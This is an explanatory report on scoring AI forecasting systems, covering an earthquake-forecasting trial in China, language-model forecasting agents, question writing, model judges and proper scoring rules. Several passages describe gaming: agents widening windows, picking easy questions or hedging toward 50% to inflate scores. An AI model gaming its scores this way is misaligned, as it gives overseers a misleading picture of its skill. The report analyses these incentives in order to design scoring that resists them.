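# Scoring AI Forecasts So That Vague Predictions Earn No Credit

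## Why counting hits rewards vague forecasts

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and deciding how much credit the forecaster deserves. Weather services, bookmakers and seismologists have long done this, and people who run AI systems that forecast elections, prices and wars now have to do it too. The obvious method is to count hits, but a forecaster can raise the count by making less specific claims. An earthquake contest in China is a good example.

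In 2023 a team at the University of Texas at Austin published the results of a 30-week trial in which an AI system forecast earthquakes in south-western China a week ahead. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, the system forecast 14 quakes within about 200 miles of where they struck, missed one and gave eight false warnings. The university's headline claim was that the system had correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes.

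Peking University's Shenzhen graduate school hosted the contest, which drew about 600 entries and covered earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and above. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* reports that the Texas team came second in 2021 and first in 2022. The team's system used signals from AETA, a network of ground stations that detect sound and electromagnetic disturbance, to make weekly forecasts in real time. Forecasting in real time deserves some respect, because earlier work of this kind had mostly tuned models on past earthquakes.

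### What the counts leave out

The 70% appears to be the share of weeks forecast correctly. The share of earthquakes forecast was 14 out of 15, or 93%. A Chinese digest of the paper by the Institute of Earthquake Forecasting dates the test data to 2021 and reports accuracy of 70%, precision of 63.63% (the share of warnings that a quake followed) and recall of 93.33% (the share of quakes that a warning preceded). All three figures are consistent with counting by week.

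| | Quake that week | No quake |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 | 8 |
| No warning | 1 | 7 |

The remaining seven weeks were quiet and had no warning, so the system was correct in 14 plus 7, or 21, of the 30 weeks (70%). On this reading, it had a warning out in 22 of the 30 weeks, and half of all weeks had a quake anyway. A forecaster who warned every week would have caught all 15 quakes, beating the Texas system on hits and misses alone. Xie, Yong and colleagues (2022) describe the same limiting case for their own forecast from the AETA stations in *Weekly earthquake prediction in a region of China*. When the warning threshold is set at zero, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both become 1.00.

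Quakes of this size are common there. *Time Series and Non-Time Series Models of Earthquake Prediction* (2022), by the group that runs the AETA network, reports 206 above magnitude 3.5 between January 2017 and January 2021, about one a week. If these quakes had occurred independently of one another, about 63% of weeks would have had at least one. Earthquakes cluster in time, so the true share is lower, and the trial's 15 weeks out of 30 look ordinary.

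The network's developers work with a rectangle running from 22 to 34 degrees north and from 98 to 107 degrees east, about 1.2 million square kilometres. If the contest used the same rectangle, a circle with a radius of 200 miles would cover over a quarter of it. A forecast also doesn't seem to have needed to be within 200 miles to count as a hit. Chen, Saad and colleagues (2024) describe a "distance error close to 200 miles" in *An AI-Assisted Real-Time Earthquake Forecasting Case Study in China*, and the Chinese digest puts the average error at 381 kilometres, or 237 miles. Someone who guessed the middle of the rectangle every week would be off by about 430 kilometres on average if quakes fell evenly across it. They don't, and someone who knew the active faults could probably do better.

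The forecasts of magnitude look no better. The university described the match as almost exact, but the average error was 0.49 of a magnitude unit. Quakes usually become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If these quakes followed that pattern, a forecaster who wrote "3.8" every week would be off by only about 0.3 on average.

The system may still have had some skill at timing. A forecaster who scattered 22 warnings at random over 30 weeks, 15 of which had a quake, would catch 14 or more of the 15 less than 2% of the time. But if 600 entrants all guessed this way, about ten would do as well by luck. Placing near the top two years running is harder to explain by luck. A forecaster could also do better than random guessing just by issuing a warning after any week with a quake, because quakes cluster. Logan Kugler reported in *Can We Predict Earthquakes?* (Communications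 of the ACM) that the US Geological Survey thought it was too soon to tell whether this was a breakthrough or a promising result that would go nowhere. The counts of 14, one and eight can't settle the matter, because they leave out how much time and ground the warnings covered and how likely a quake was regardless of the warnings.

A *window* is the range of time, area and size within which an event must fall to count. The Texas windows lasted a week and covered magnitudes of 3.5 and above, but their area is unclear. The *base rate* is how often such events happen in such windows, estimated from the past. The *baseline* is the reference forecast that a forecaster must beat to earn credit, and its probability is written p0. A simple baseline for the contest would give every week the base rate, roughly 50%.

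A baseline of that kind is a probability, while a warning is a plain yes, and seismologists consider the difference important. Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza (2025), in *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting*, reserve "prediction" for a statement of time, place and magnitude specific enough to act on, for example by ordering an evacuation. They use "forecast" for a probability covering a region and a period, such as a 20% chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake in Southern California within 30 years. They add that most AI-based earthquake forecasts have not undergone the field's standard tests, and they ask for comparison with well-tuned baselines.

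### Forecasts by language-model agents

Newer forecasters mostly give probabilities. Many are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting agent as a system in which such a model contributes to a scored prediction about something not yet observed. Whoever writes the forecasting question sets the target, the date the answer is due and the rule for *resolution*, which means deciding from a named source whether the event happened or what value occurred. The agent may use only information available before it makes the forecast. It works in a loop, choosing an action (a web search, a calculation or a call to a specialist model), reading the result and updating its notes, until it stops and gives a probability, a number or a range. With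 no tools and only one step, it would be a chatbot answering a prompt.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried such an agent, built by the company FutureSearch, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the agent had launched three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and their forecasts cannot be scored until the question falls due in 2040.

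By late 2026 the best AI agents forecast about as well as the most skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with proven records of unusual accuracy. It had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, however. On 1 December Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. When margins are this small, a careless scoring method can easily reverse the ranking.

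### Ways of being vague

The most obvious kind of vagueness is an undefined target. The US Geological Survey asks for a date and time, a place and a magnitude, and complains of amateur predictions "so general that there will always be an earthquake that fits". Careful people also leave targets undefined. The human forecaster in Alexander's trial gave a range because the wording was ambiguous, and he mentions elsewhere in the piece that halving colds could mean halving the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. The agent also pointed out that the United States has no routine count of colds across its population, so there may be no source for resolving the question.

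A forecast can also have a clear target but a window so broad that the event is almost certain to fall within it. Suppose the chance of a quake in the Sichuan and Yunnan region is 50% in any one week and that weeks are independent. Then the chance of at least one quake in four weeks is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Stretching the window from one week to four makes a hit much more likely, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Widening the area or lowering the minimum magnitude has the same effect.

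An agent forecasting a quantity can get more hits by giving a wider range. If it puts next month's oil price between $20 and $200 a barrel, it will be right nearly every time. A score that counts only whether the price landed inside the range will rank it above an agent that said $70 to $80 and was sometimes wrong.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be vague in a subtler way, by hedging toward the middle. If an agent answers 50%, no single outcome can prove it wrong. Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that language models tend to drift toward 50%, and that the investment firm Bridgewater corrects its own forecasting system for this with a statistical adjustment.

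Probability forecasts can be judged on calibration and sharpness. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcome, so 95% is sharper than 60% and a range of $10 is sharper than one of $180. Someone who said "50%" in each of the 30 contest weeks would have been perfectly calibrated, because 15 of those weeks had quakes, but would not have helped anyone decide which week to worry about. Sharpness alone is just as easy to achieve, by saying 99% every time. Xu and colleagues, following the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

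The last kind of vagueness comes from which questions a forecaster chooses to answer. A forecaster who answers only when the outcome is nearly obvious will have a high hit rate. Alexander points out that a 100% hit rate on whether the sun will come up tomorrow is unimpressive, so a claim to get 85% of questions right means little until one knows how hard they were. An agent that may decline questions can raise its hit rate this way even if none of its forecasts is vague.

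### A small example

Suppose ten court rulings are each certain to come within the next 52 weeks, and every week is equally likely. Three forecasters predict when each ruling will come. For every ruling, Anna names the whole year, Ben names a quarter (13 weeks) and Chloe names a single week.

| Forecaster | Window | Hits out of 10 | Hits expected from guessing | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
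|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 52 weeks | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Ben | 13 weeks | 5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Chloe | 1 week | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

Counting hits ranks these forecasters in exactly the wrong order. Anna has the best hit rate, but her forecasts gave no information. Although Chloe was wrong eight times out of ten, she was right ten times as often as someone guessing with the same window would be, and hers is the only record here that is hard to explain by luck.

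Counting hits distorts the ranking and also changes what forecasters say. If Chloe knows she will be paid for each hit, she does best to leave out what she knows about the week and answer "this year". A developer who trains or selects agents on hit rate rewards the same vagueness.

### What a score has to do

A sound scoring rule must therefore give zero to a forecast that adds nothing to the baseline and give the best score to honest reporting.

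The first condition denies credit to Anna, to the contestant who warns every week and to the forecaster of sunrises. If the baseline already gives an event 98%, repeating 98% earns nothing, however often the event happens. Forecasts worse than the baseline should score below zero, or a forecaster could guess wildly without penalty.

Under the second condition, a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely should expect its best score from saying 60%, and a lower score from hedging to 50% or exaggerating to 99%. Counting hits also fails this condition, because if any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", 51% and 99% get the same score.

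A score can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose a forecaster states a probability p, and the score pays p − p0 if the event happens and p0 − p if it does not. Someone who copies the baseline gets zero, as required. But a forecaster who believes the chance is q expects to earn

q(p − p0) + (1 − q)(p0 − p) = (2q − 1)(p − p0).

With q at 0.6, this comes to 0.2 × (p − p0), which grows as p rises, so a forecaster that believes 60% expects its best score from reporting 100%.

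## Turning a prediction into a question that can be scored

Both of those conditions need a probability stated in advance and an outcome that everyone reads the same way. An agent's ordinary prose often has neither. Suppose that on 31 December 2026 an agent advising a company writes of some country, "Unrest is likely to intensify in the coming months." This leaves unclear what counts as unrest, how much more of it would count as intensifying, and which months it covers, and it uses "likely" instead of a probability. To score it, someone has to rewrite it as a question with exactly one right answer, and that person has a lot of influence over the score.

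### Why "likely" cannot be scored

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered the trouble with such words by accident. In March 1951 his office told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He drew up a chart that tied a few words to numbers ("probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points), but some colleagues thought it gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

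Larger surveys have found the same spread. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, quizzed more than 5,000 people and found that their answers varied most for "realistic possibility" of the phrases he tried, although British officials define it as 40 to 50%. seanthimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates 5,174 people's answers, apparently from the same quiz. The middle 80% of answers for "realistic possibility" range from 25% to 80%. Answers for "likely" varied less, with a median of 75% and a middle range of 60 to 85%.

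Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means when the event is rare. Of 19 avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One explanation is that a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high to someone who knows how rarely it happens. If so, these forecasters were using "likely" to mean "more likely than usual", without stating the usual rate. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66 to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO.

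The number assigned to a word like "likely" greatly affects the score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If "likely" means 60%, the score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If it means 85%, the scores are 0.02 and 0.72. Anyone who picks the number after the outcome is known can pick the one that gives the better score. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that ordinary debate offers "rhetorical cover" for failures of this kind.

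The scorer should ask the agent that wrote the sentence for a number, which it can easily give, rather than have a second language model translate the word into one. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 such expressions. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher numbers, including an average of about 51% for "possible", against 37% for people. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model gave the same word a higher number when it judged the accompanying statement to be true. A judge model's own view on unrest would therefore affect the number it assigned to the forecaster's word.

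*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people, who agreed more closely on a report's meaning when it gave numerical ranges beside words such as "likely". But "likely (60–90%)" still leaves the scorer to choose a probability between 60% and 90%.

### Writing the question

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, uses a "clairvoyance test" for questions. Someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a sample question from the tournament: would a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 kill at least one person? That is far better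 than "tensions may rise", but it might still fail the test because it is unclear whether a fatal brawl aboard a fishing boat would count.

A clairvoyant could settle Scott Alexander's question about colds, but a question must also be one that an ordinary judge can settle using a named source. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) frame this as a check on whether ten people looking at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. Bosse and colleagues work at FutureSearch, the company whose agent Alexander tried, and their instructions to question-writing models are among the most detailed in print. The procedure below draws on those instructions and uses the sentence about unrest as its example.

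1. Define the event so that a stranger could recognise it. If the idea is too loose, replace it with a narrower sign of the same thing. Bosse and colleagues suggest asking about missiles fired instead of "war". For unrest, the event could be a protest listed in the Protest Monitor, an invented public database.
2. Set the threshold, and say whether a value exactly on it counts. "At least 25%" and "more than 25%" are different questions.
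3. Draw the place. For unrest, this is the whole country, within the borders that the Monitor uses.
4. Give an opening and a closing time, with a time zone. Without an opening time, events that have already happened may count. Here the window opens at 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027 and closes at 23:59 UTC on 30 June.
5. Name the source, and the day on which the judge will read it. The source must be sure to exist by then. A figure that a consultancy might publish some day won't do. Here the judge reads the Monitor's file on 31 July 2027.
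6. List answers that cover every outcome without overlapping, and ask for a probability on each, adding up to 100%. A yes-or-no question needs only one number. A claim about a date or an amount needs probabilities spread over the possible values.
7. Write down what happens in disputed cases. If the Monitor revises its counts after 31 July, the judge ignores the revision. If it closes before then, the judge annuls the question for every forecaster.

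The sixth step is easy to get wrong when the answers are names. A question about the next prime minister needs to offer the main candidates, "someone else" and "nobody confirmed by the closing date" as answers. Without the last two, the forecaster has to spread all its probability over the listed candidates, and no answer is right if parliament picks someone unlisted or postpones the vote past the closing date.

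A forecaster may also have probability left over because it hasn't worked out where a chain of events leads. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, by Wen and Gui, describes WorldFork, a system that turns a public event into branching timelines and records the share of probability on branches that have not reached an outcome. This unresolved share is different from "none of these", an outcome the source can confirm. Suppose an agent puts 50% on yes, 30% on no and leaves 20% unresolved. Dividing the remainder equally gives 60% for yes, and dividing it in proportion gives 62.5%. Giving all of it to one side gives 50% or 70%. The scorer has to fix the rule in advance, or forecasters can use the unresolved share as another way to avoid committing to a probability. Wen and Gui specify a rule for extracting a probability that can be scored. On 24 past events with identifying details masked,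 branching lowered the system's Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214, but with so few events the improvement could be due to chance.

Throwing out awkward cases later, instead of settling them at the seventh step, can bias the scores. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) describes a test set that leaves out questions from the forecasting site Metaculus if the site marked them as ambiguous, their criteria changed, or their outcome fell outside the range on offer. Leaving out the out-of-range outcomes probably makes forecasters look better than they are, because few people expected many of those outcomes. An answer such as "above the range" would have kept those questions in. Seismologists have also argued after the fact about which quakes counted, most notably over the alarms of a method called Reverse Tracing of Precursors.

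### One sentence, three questions

The procedure still leaves open the most important choice, which is what "intensify" means. The table gives three precise readings of the sentence, all using the window, country and source above. When asked what probability it meant by "likely", the agent answers 75%. The last column is the odds at 75% divided by the odds at the base rate, where the odds are p/(1 − p).

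| Reading | Base rate | Odds at base rate | Odds at 75% | Claim multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one month has more protests than December 2026 | 86% | 6 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.5 |
| The six-month total is at least 25% above that of July to December 2026 | 30% | 3 to 7 | 3 to 1 | 7 |
| At least one month has 25 or more deaths at protests | 4% | 1 to 24 | 3 to 1 | 72 |

The second and third base rates are invented, but the first can be derived. If the monthly counts go up and down without a trend, December has the highest count of the seven months one time in seven, so some later month exceeds it six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. On that reading, the agent's 75% is below the base rate, so its prediction implies that unrest is less likely to intensify than usual, even though it sounds like a warning.

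On the third reading, the same sentence is an extraordinary claim. To move from 4% to 75%, an agent needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 72, such as a leaked order to fire on crowds. Most agents that write "likely to intensify" have no such evidence. If this agent had to give a separate probability for each reading, it might say 88%, 40% and 6%. Those probabilities multiply the odds by 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5, modest increases that reading the news might support.

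If March 2027 has a few more protests than December and nothing else changes, a generous judge will award a hit on the first reading. If the scorer then takes the base rate from the third reading, the agent seems to have foreseen something with a 4% chance. An agent that knew nothing could make one such claim about each of a hundred countries and collect about 86 hits where the scorer expected four. The baseline must therefore come from the same reading used to award the hit. Requiring 25 deaths for a hit while taking the baseline from the first reading would make a good forecaster look hopeless.

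Few people would do this deliberately, but it happens easily when one person decides which predictions count as hits and another looks up the base rate. The earthquake contest in China has a similar problem, because without a clear distance limit for hits, nobody can say how large an area the baseline should cover.

The forecaster should therefore see the precise question and put a number on it before the window opens. If the forecaster is no longer available, the scorer can list the plausible readings of the prediction and report the result under each, but can't fairly pick one after seeing the outcome.

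### How AI benchmarks write their questions

A person can do all this for ten questions, but tests of AI forecasters need hundreds or thousands. Bosse and colleagues used language models with web access instead. They began with about 2,500 seeds, mostly news articles, and had a model propose rough questions from each one. A second step rewrote each of the 14,073 rough questions to include definitions, dates and a source. Other models then checked the results for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, roughly one in nine.

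Outside forecasters accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149 questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. An agent that had learned only to answer no to such questions would look informed. A baseline for these questions should use the same rule, so that the agent gets no credit for it.

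Two of the instructions work better for building a test than for checking a claim somebody has already made. One says that models may move a numerical threshold to where the outcome is most uncertain, which makes a better question but not the one the forecaster answered. The other rules out questions such as whether a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike by a given date, because a forecaster can't do much better than the base rate. Excluding these questions is a sensible way to separate good agents from bad ones, but it means that a score on the test shows little about how an agent behaves when it should answer with the base rate, as earthquake forecasters usually should.

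Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a guesser is right half the time on an evenly balanced set. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that call for a name or a place instead. One sample asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, names the parliament's official announcement as the source, and requires the full name. A model drafted three questions from each of 248,321 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. More than 40% of the questions it then selected contained the answer in their own text. After all the filters, 7% of the drafts remained.

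Some of the training questions were hardly forecasts. One asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025, and its background note mentions that South Africa holds the G20 presidency. Chandak and colleagues score one answer and its probability q, giving 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The rule rewards honest probabilities, but a score of zero corresponds to having no confidence, not to repeating what everybody knows. An agent that says South Africa at 95% therefore gets 0.9975 out of a possible 1. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues rejected by hand any question whose answer was already established or that had more than one right answer, and kept 302 of the first 1,000.

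In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) have a model write questions from groups of articles. They score each question for clarity, measurability, answerability and timing before adding it to the test.

### What a model judge gets wrong

Open-ended answers need a judge that treats "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same answer. Chandak and colleagues used one model as the judge in training and a different one in testing, so that their forecaster could not raise its test score by exploiting the training judge's quirks. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and people who checked 207 questions by hand agreed with the judges more than 95% of the time.

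Those figures measure whether the judge can match an answer to the answer key, not whether the key is right. In one published example, the question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025, and the key was India. The model answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. However, President Trump had published a letter on 7 July that set a 25% tariff on South Korean goods, so the answer fits the question as written. Later versions of the model lowered their confidence to 60% and then to about 30%, and the score improved to −0.36 and −0.09. Chandak and colleagues present this as a model that stays wrong and learns to hedge. If the key had accepted South Korea, the first answer would have scored 0.98, and lowering the confidence would have reduced the score.

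When there is no answer key, the judge has to find out what happened. Bosse and colleagues gave each question to three copies of the model Gemini 3 Pro and used a fourth model, Opus 4.5, for the 131 of 1,499 questions on which the three disagreed. An expert then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. In two, the judge had swapped yes and no. In the other two, it had answered a question that it should have annulled because the named source never published the data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the judge gets 4.9% of questions wrong and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling. At Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% have historically been annulled. With only 100 checks, the judge's true error rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

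The judge annulled far too few questions. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions were faulty, it should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, and the Gemini copies on their own would have annulled none. The Gemini copies tended to rely on search snippets without checking that the question allowed the source. The judges also struggled with databases that require filling in a form, with long PDF files, and above all with showing that something had not happened. If nobody would have reported an obscure customs notice or a tender, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence for "no".

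Errors like these don't affect all forecasters equally. Suppose the judge reverses a share e of the answers at random. A forecaster who honestly says p then has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) + e(1 − 2p)²,

where the first term is the score with a perfect judge. At p = 0.5 the second term is zero, so someone who always says 50% loses nothing. At p = 0.95 and a reversal rate of 2%, as in the hand-checked sample, the expected score worsens from 0.048 to 0.064. The difference, 0.016, is about the gap between the two best models in the same test, which scored 0.134 and 0.149. A careless judge therefore helps vague forecasters at the expense of sharp ones.

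An audit should begin with a random sample of questions that a person resolves without seeing the judge's answer or any forecasts. The sample has to include questions on which the judges were unanimous, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bosse and colleagues found 70 disagreements between two copies with identical instructions and at least 100 between either of them and a copy with different instructions. Varying the instructions, or better, the model, therefore exposes more errors. Estimating an error rate of around 4% to within two percentage points takes roughly 370 checks, or about 80 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues report for careful work.

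If that is too expensive, the auditor can add a second sample of questions where the recorded outcome contradicted a confident forecast, since correcting a wrong outcome changes scores most on those questions. The auditor must choose them by a rule that treats every forecaster alike, and must apply each correction to everyone's score. A developer who rechecks only its own agent's misses will find real mistakes in the answer key, but will fix only those that lowered its score. The auditor should also include some questions that have no valid answer, to see whether the judge annuls them, and require the judge to save a dated copy of the page it relied on. On one question about federal road-safety grants, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the "last updated" date on the current web page, while Opus 4.5, under some instructions, looked up archived copies from the period in question.

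## Scoring the probability of a yes-or-no event

Once a judge has resolved the question, a scoring rule turns the stated probability p and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, into a score. Under the Brier, log and spherical rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Used alone, however, these rules still give credit to a forecaster who repeats what everybody knows.

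### Three scores

The Brier score, (p − outcome)², runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely confident mistake. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Its best value is 0, and it has no worst value, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches 0. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

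| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log, if it happens | Log, if not | Spherical, if it happens | Spherical, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 | −0.16 | −1.90 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.00 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |

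A forecaster who says 99% instead of 95% gains little under any of the rules if the event happens. If it doesn't, the extra confidence worsens the Brier score by 0.08 and the log score by 1.6.

Published Brier scores come in more than one version. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are double those in this report. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the squared errors for all the possible answers to a question, and there may be several. On one of its test sets, spreading the probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. On the yes-or-no version used here, an even split always scores 0.25.

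### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only at p = q.

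For the log score the expected value is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), or (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). Here the sign runs the other way, positive below q and negative above it, so the score peaks at p = q. A rule with a single best report, equal to the forecaster's belief, is *strictly proper*.

A geometric proof shows that forecasters maximize their expected spherical score only by reporting their true belief. The belief q corresponds to an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q), and the report p to an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is greatest when the angle is zero, which happens only when p = q.

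The expected Brier score can also be rearranged into two parts:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part depends only on the question, so honest reporting cannot remove it. The second part is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes.

### What hedging costs

An agent that shifts its forecast from the true probability toward 50% worsens its expected Brier score by the square of the shift. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on Bridgewater's system, describes language models turning a true probability of 0.85 into a forecast of 0.6. Forecasting 0.85 gives an expected Brier score of 0.1275. Forecasting 0.6 adds 0.25², or 0.0625, making the score about 50% worse. The expected log score drops from −0.42 to −0.57. Alur and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on human feedback, and they quote the kind of reasoning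 that accompanies it: "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe."

Their remedy is to push each forecast away from 50% along a fitted curve, a method called Platt scaling. A simple version raises the odds to a power. Squaring the odds turns 60% (odds of 1.5) into 69% (odds of 2.25) and 80% into 94%. If the true chance was 85%, moving from 60% to 69% cuts the penalty for hedging from 0.0625 to 0.025. If 60% was right, the correction adds a penalty of 0.0085. The scorer or developer therefore has to know that the agent hedges and choose the power from older questions.

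It is harder to tell whether the strongest agents hedge. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* gives the clearest accounts. In one, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate in October 2025 the probability that New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many, which makes 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable and answered 25%. More than 2 million people voted, and the answer earned a Brier score of 0.56. The same agent gave 8% to a UN Security Council ceasefire resolution after describing the route by which the council later adopted one. It also gave 10% to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, which came a month later when Trump called Maduro.

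These cases are limited evidence because they came from an audit of the agent's worst forecasts. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, had expert forecasters examine 130 of the agent's 1,417 forecasts, chosen because they were the least accurate or the furthest behind a better system. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24, and only some of these involved retreating from a good forecast to a more cautious one. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 8% still happen 8% of the time, so a search through its worst scores will find sound forecasts. The turnout case is stronger evidence of an error because the agent's answer was inconsistent with its own arithmetic. The audit also found cases where the agent was too confident. It gave 72% to a Nigerian university strike that never came, having taken a union leader's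 threat at face value, and 85% to a fall in the Argentine peso that was smaller than the question required.

Calibration across all the questions is better evidence. Liptay and colleagues report that the leading agents' calibration curves "sag", as those of human forecasters do. If that means the curves lie below the line of perfect calibration, events happened less often than the agents predicted. Their 20% forecasts would then be too cautious and their 80% forecasts overconfident, so pushing all forecasts away from 50% would improve some and worsen others.

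*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) gives clearer evidence of hedging. Across the 104 matches, the outcomes that each of the four agents favoured happened more often than its stated probabilities implied. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency after sorting forecasts into bins, ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. However, favourites also won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied, so the agents' apparent caution was probably partly due to favourites doing unusually well.

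Calibration error is a useful addition to the Brier score but can't replace it. Gemini was the best calibrated of the four World Cup agents on its top picks but had the worst Brier score. Liptay and colleagues found the same with Grok 4.20. If a share r of the questions resolves yes, the mean Brier score equals r(1 − r), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. They call this credit refinement. In their results, Claude Opus 4.6 had a penalty of 0.005 and a credit of 0.073, for a score of 0.131. Grok had a smaller penalty, 0.003, but also a smaller credit, 0.039, and scored 0.165. These figures put r(1 − r) at about 0.198, so about 27% of the questions resolved yes. Someone who answered 27% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but still scored 0.198.

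### The agent that picks easy questions

The first part of the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), lets vague predictions earn credit. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0475 for a 95% event and 0.16 for a 20% event, even though neither forecaster is more honest or better informed. An agent that chooses its own questions will score better if it chooses the 95% events, and the simplest way to make an event 95% likely is to give it a broad window.

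The Sichuan and Yunnan quakes show how much this is worth. Suppose again that each week has a 50% chance of a quake and that weeks are independent. The table gives the expected scores of an agent that knows only these facts, chooses its own window, and honestly reports the chance of a quake in it.

| Window | Honest forecast | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
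| 2 weeks | 75% | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.79 |
| 4 weeks | 94% | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.94 |
| 8 weeks | 99.6% | 0.004 | −0.03 | 0.996 |

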